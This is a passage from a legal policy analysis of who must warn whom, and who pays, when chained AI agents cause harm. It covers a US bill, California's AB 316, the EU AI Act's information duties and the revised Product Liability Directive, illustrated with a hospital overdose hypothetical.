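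The bill would also prohibit contract terms that waive a person's rights, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability. The ban would cover a developer's contracts with deployers and both companies' terms and conditions. In the Singapore example, Company Y's statement that the user is responsible for whatever the assistant does would probably be unenforceable against Alice. Y could still tell her about the assistant's risks, because the bill doesn't restrict disclosures. It is less clear whether the bill would prevent a model developer from requiring a builder to reimburse it, since such a clause would leave the developer fully liable to the patient and change only who pays in the end.

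The bill does not expressly let a developer rely on an intermediary to pass on a warning. A developer could argue that reliance is part of reasonable care, since a prudent company may leave a warning to a builder that knows the hospitals. The patient would reply that the drafters included an exception for obvious dangers and could have included one for intermediaries. A court would probably treat reliance as one factor in deciding whether the developer took reasonable care. Under California's test in *Webb*, by contrast, reliance is a separate defence.

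### What California's AB 316 rules out

AB 316, a California law, stops companies from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. In the hospital example, neither the model developer nor the builder nor the hospital could escape liability by saying that the model dropped the concentration by itself.

AB 316 creates no duty to warn and leaves the other defences in place. A defendant can still dispute that its system caused the injury or that the harm was foreseeable, and can present evidence that somebody else was at fault. The developer could blame the builder for not testing the agent, the builder could blame the developer for hiding its test results, and both could blame the hospital for not checking its orders. The law does not settle how much each should pay.

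The division of fault can determine how much the patient receives. In California negligence cases, each defendant generally pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. Suppose a jury awards $1 million in such damages and assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the developer and 40 per cent to the builder. If the builder is bankrupt, the patient loses $400,000. The developer's lawyers therefore have good reason to argue that the builder should have found the flaw. The patient's best answer would be a record showing that the developer never told the builder about it.

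## European Union: information duties and the new product liability law

Two European laws affect warnings in chains of AI agents. The AI Act sets out what companies must tell one another about certain AI models and systems, and regulators enforce it with fines. The revised Product Liability Directive lets people injured by a defective product, including software, claim compensation from its makers. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026.

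Under the AI Act, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it to use under its own name. An agent builder is normally a provider. A model developer is the provider of a "general-purpose AI model", which can do many different tasks.

### What companies must tell one another

| From | To | What | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Companies that build on it | Documentation of its capabilities and limitations | 53 |
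| Supplier of a model, tool or other part | Provider of a high-risk system | Whatever the provider needs to comply, as agreed in writing | 25 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Deployers | Instructions, including known and foreseeable risks | 13 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Distributors and deployers | Notice of corrections if the system breaks the rules | 20 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Provider and authorities | Risks and serious incidents | 26 |

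Article 53 requires model developers to give builders "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of a model (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024; AGORA's unofficial copy of the original Act). Annex XII lists the minimum contents of the documentation, such as the model's intended tasks, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. Error rates and known faults are not on the list, so the developer in the hospital example could complete every item without mentioning the dropped concentrations. The developer would probably still breach Article 53, because a builder that does not know about the dropped concentrations does not have a good understanding of the model's limitations.

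Article 53 requires the developer to keep this documentation up to date and make it available, but does not expressly require the developer to tell builders when something changes. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, written for the think tank CERRE, distinguishes information that a supplier "pushes" to its customers from information that customers must "pull" by asking. Pushing works better when customers may not know that the information exists, as with a newly discovered fault, but under Article 53 builders are left to ask about such faults themselves.

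Providers of high-risk systems have more detailed duties to deployers. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, their instructions must state the accuracy they found in testing and any known or foreseeable circumstance that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Colorado's new law covers only known limitations, so avoiding testing reduces what a provider must disclose less in Europe than in Colorado.

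If a provider has reason to think its system does not comply with the Act, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately, and to inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. This duty has no 90-day allowance, but it depends on non-compliance rather than danger. A provider that discovers a fault but decides the system's accuracy is still "appropriate", the Act's standard, might therefore send no notice.

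Deployers must also report problems back up the chain. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must stop using a high-risk system if it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk, and must tell the authorities and the provider or distributor without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. One hospital's report could therefore lead the builder to correct its agent and notify every other hospital that uses it. But these articles do not require the builder to pass the report to the model developer, so hospitals that use a different builder's agent on the same model might not be told. Schnurr suggests that suppliers share news of incidents in other systems that use the same part.

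### Application dates and the hospital

Article 53 has applied since August 2025, but developers whose models were already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the other four duties, which concern only high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

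If the overdose happens in an EU country in 2027, Article 53 is therefore probably the only one of these duties that matters. The high-risk duties in force by 2028 would not help the patient much, because the stock agent is probably not high-risk. Ordering medicine is not a listed high-risk use. The amended Act treats a component whose failure endangers health as a "safety component", but only if it belongs to a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment. A stock agent that only sends orders is not part of a medical device.

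The agent that ranks nurses is high-risk because hiring is a listed use. As in Colorado, the law will require more warning about a missing licence than about a missing concentration. But if a builder puts the ranking agent on the market in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, a private hospital may never be entitled to the Article 13 instructions. This exemption also gives the builder a reason to put off a redesign that might fix the fault.

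### Agreements with suppliers

The European Commission's *Article 25*, as amended in 2026, requires a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give. The amendments added fines for breaking this rule. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not, even if they publish their models for anyone to download. Such a developer may not know who downloads its model, so it is hard to see how it could sign an agreement with every builder that does.

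A separate rule applies when a company turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general office agent to rank nurses. That company becomes the provider, and the original provider must tell it about "known limitations and failure modes". The amendments added that phrase, which would cover the missing licences. But the original provider does not have this duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

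The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it harder for a provider to avoid all these duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the system would count as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promoted them. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission is preparing separate ones on Article 25.

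### When there is no contract

In the Colorado example, the ranking agent relied on a licence-checking agent from an open directory. Article 25 assumes that two companies will negotiate an agreement, but the companies behind these agents may never have heard of each other. Schnurr considers written agreements infeasible for connections that an agent makes while running. The supplier may not know that a high-risk system is using its service. Offering the service for free does not by itself exempt the supplier, since free services are usually not open-source.

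Schnurr proposes that a supplier should owe these duties only if it has a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Other information would pass from company to company through existing contracts. This could reduce the number of agreements needed. Suppose 20 companies build high-risk systems on one general-purpose agent, which uses 5 models and 10 tools from different suppliers. If every builder needed an agreement with the agent's maker and all 15 suppliers, that would take 320 agreements, compared with 35 if each company dealt only with its direct suppliers.

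The drawback is that every warning from a model developer would have to pass through the agent's maker, which may fail to forward it. The licence-checking company would owe nothing, because it has no contract. Schnurr argues that the rules for high-risk AI could otherwise spread to much of the digital economy. That concern is fair for a search engine that an agent happens to consult, but weaker for a service that advertises licence checks to employers. CERRE says that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that includes the paper, though the views are Schnurr's own. All three companies could benefit from narrower duties.

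The wholesaler's agent in the hospital example fits Article 25 even less well, because it trades with the hospital's agent and is not obviously "used or integrated" in it. At present the Act gives neither company a clear duty to tell the other how its agent handles a missing concentration.

### Do the Act's roles fit agents?

Critics argue that the Act's division between providers and deployers suits agents badly. *Mind The Gap* (2026) says the division "collapses" when a deployer takes a downloadable model, adds software that lets it act repeatedly and connects it to a live database. But a model alone is not a complete AI system, so the company that builds an agent around it is the agent's provider as well as its deployer. Because one company can have both roles, this objection is weaker than it sounds.

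*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticizes the Act more moderately. It accepts that dividing responsibility along the chain reduces some imbalances of power, but finds that significant ones remain. It also argues that some risks are best handled in the model rather than by each builder separately. The dropped concentration is a good example, because one correction by the developer could protect every hospital.

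Nannini and Smith (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a provider's basic task is to make an exhaustive inventory of what its agent does, which systems it connects to and whom it affects. They conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements. A provider could hardly make such an inventory for an agent that finds its partners in an open directory.

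In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says the existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents", so the rules for models and systems apply to them. It calls its thinking preliminary. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that when the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, gave an early version of this view in 2025, the EU lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky warned that the definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions.

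The Commission seems right that the Act covers most agents. But this coverage does not determine which of two companies must warn the other when their agents interact, and the 2026 amendments added no rule for it.

### A warning does not cure a defect

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, largely avoids the dispute over whether software is a product. It covers software whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Under the directive, the agent builder is the manufacturer of the agent, and the model developer is the manufacturer of a component. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is responsible for that product.

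Liability is strict, so the patient does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's instructions and warnings, among other circumstances. However, according to the directive's introductory text, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

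Warnings still matter when they define how people should use a product. If a builder clearly states that its agent cannot read handwritten orders, a hospital is not entitled to expect that it can. But no hospital expects an ordering agent to leave out the concentration, and a notice about the fault does not change what patients are entitled to expect.

Suppose the developer sends the builder a precise notice about the 1-in-400 fault, and the builder does nothing. Under the US reliance test, the developer could escape liability if it had actually and reasonably relied on the builder to warn hospitals. The directive contains no such defence. The builder's failure to act does not reduce what the developer owes the patient, and no contract can exclude or limit that liability.

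The developer's best argument would rest on a different defence, under which the manufacturer of a defective component is not liable if the finished product's defect is attributable to that product's design. The developer could argue that the builder knew of the fault but designed the agent without a check for missing concentrations. The patient would answer that the agent was unsafe because the model dropped a number, and that the lack of a check does not make the original fault the agent's rather than the model's. The patient's answer seems stronger, but European courts have not yet applied the directive to a case like this.

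The notice would matter more when the companies divide the cost. National law governs claims between them, and a builder that ignored a specific notice would struggle to make the developer pay its share.

### Updates and connected products

A manufacturer's responsibility can continue after the sale. The directive considers a product within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can supply updates, and courts assess the product's safety up to the moment it leaves that control. A company can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause was within its control and was software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety.

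So if the developer discovers the fault in June 2027 and could correct it, emailing the builder is probably not enough to avoid liability. The directive makes companies liable for injuries that result from a missing update, although it does not order them to issue updates. A manufacturer should not be liable if it supplied the update and the hospital failed to install it.

The directive also requires courts deciding whether a product is defective to consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A foreseeable interaction between two agents can therefore help prove that either is defective, whereas in *DeVries* the US Supreme Court rejected foreseeability alone as a basis for a duty to warn. In the version of the example where the hospital's agent deliberately leaves the strength blank and the second wholesaler's agent fills it in,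 the builder should expect some wholesalers' software to guess, and the wholesaler's software company should expect some orders to arrive incomplete.

The builder is liable for a defective component only if it integrated or connected the component itself, or authorised or consented to somebody else doing so. Making a connection technically possible does not count as consent, so the builder is not responsible for every agent in an open directory. The patient would do better to argue that the hospital's agent was itself defective because it sent medicine orders with blanks to companies it had never dealt with.

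### Proving the defect

The patient must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the patient has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the developer's test report, while protecting the company's trade secrets. If the developer does not disclose the report when ordered to, the court must presume that the product was defective.

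The court must also presume a defect if

1. the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or
2. an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the injury.

A medicine order that leaves out the concentration looks like an obvious malfunction. The first presumption is less useful here, because it is doubtful whether Article 53 of the AI Act, which requires documentation, is a safety rule of that kind. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the patient shows that they are likely. Companies can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

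A company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence would not help a builder that ran too few test orders to see the fault, because a larger test would probably have revealed it. The defence does not depend on whether a careful builder would have run the larger test, although that might decide an American negligence case.

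### Who pays for the overdose in 2027

This example assumes that the builder first sold its agent and the developer released its model in early 2027, and that the hospital's country has put the directive into national law, which member states must do by 9 December 2026. If the companies had put both products on the market before that date, the 1985 directive would normally apply, and the patient might first have to argue that software is a product. A substantial modification after that date, including one made by a software update, could bring an older agent under the new rules.

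The patient can sue the builder for the defective agent and the developer for the defective model. Each is liable for the whole loss, so the patient can collect all of it from either. If a court awards €1 million and the builder is bankrupt, the developer pays the full amount. In the California example, the patient lost the bankrupt builder's share. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient may also be able to claim from the company that imported its product or from its authorised representative.

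Unless the hospital substantially modified the agent, it is not a manufacturer, so a claim against it would depend on national law. Its failure to check the order would not reduce the developer's and builder's liability to the patient.

The directive lets a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product waive, by contract, its right to recover compensation from that company. Such a waiver could protect a start-up that supplies a drug database to the builder, but it would not protect a small builder from a large developer, which is the imbalance that worried the Singapore group.

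### Losses the directive leaves out

Only natural persons can claim. They can recover for death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property not used exclusively for work, and for the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. They cannot recover for purely financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy.

The hospital therefore has no claim under the directive for the wasted delivery or the postponed operations if the pharmacist notices the wrong strength in time. Neither does the nurse who lost a job because the agent dropped a licence. In the Singapore example, the people whose documents leaked could not use the directive to recover the money thieves stole from them. This gap matters for agents that make payments. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for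 harm to people, but not for lost money. It also reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses from an AI agent.

These claimants would need a contract or a claim under national law, which varies by country. French courts, for instance, are generally more willing than German ones to compensate purely financial losses caused by negligence.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped with some of these claims by making fault easier to prove, for businesses as well as individuals. It would not have changed which losses national law covers. The Commission later withdrew it. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the EU lawmaker Brando Benifei discussed the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc,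 2026) reports that European lawmakers were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back.
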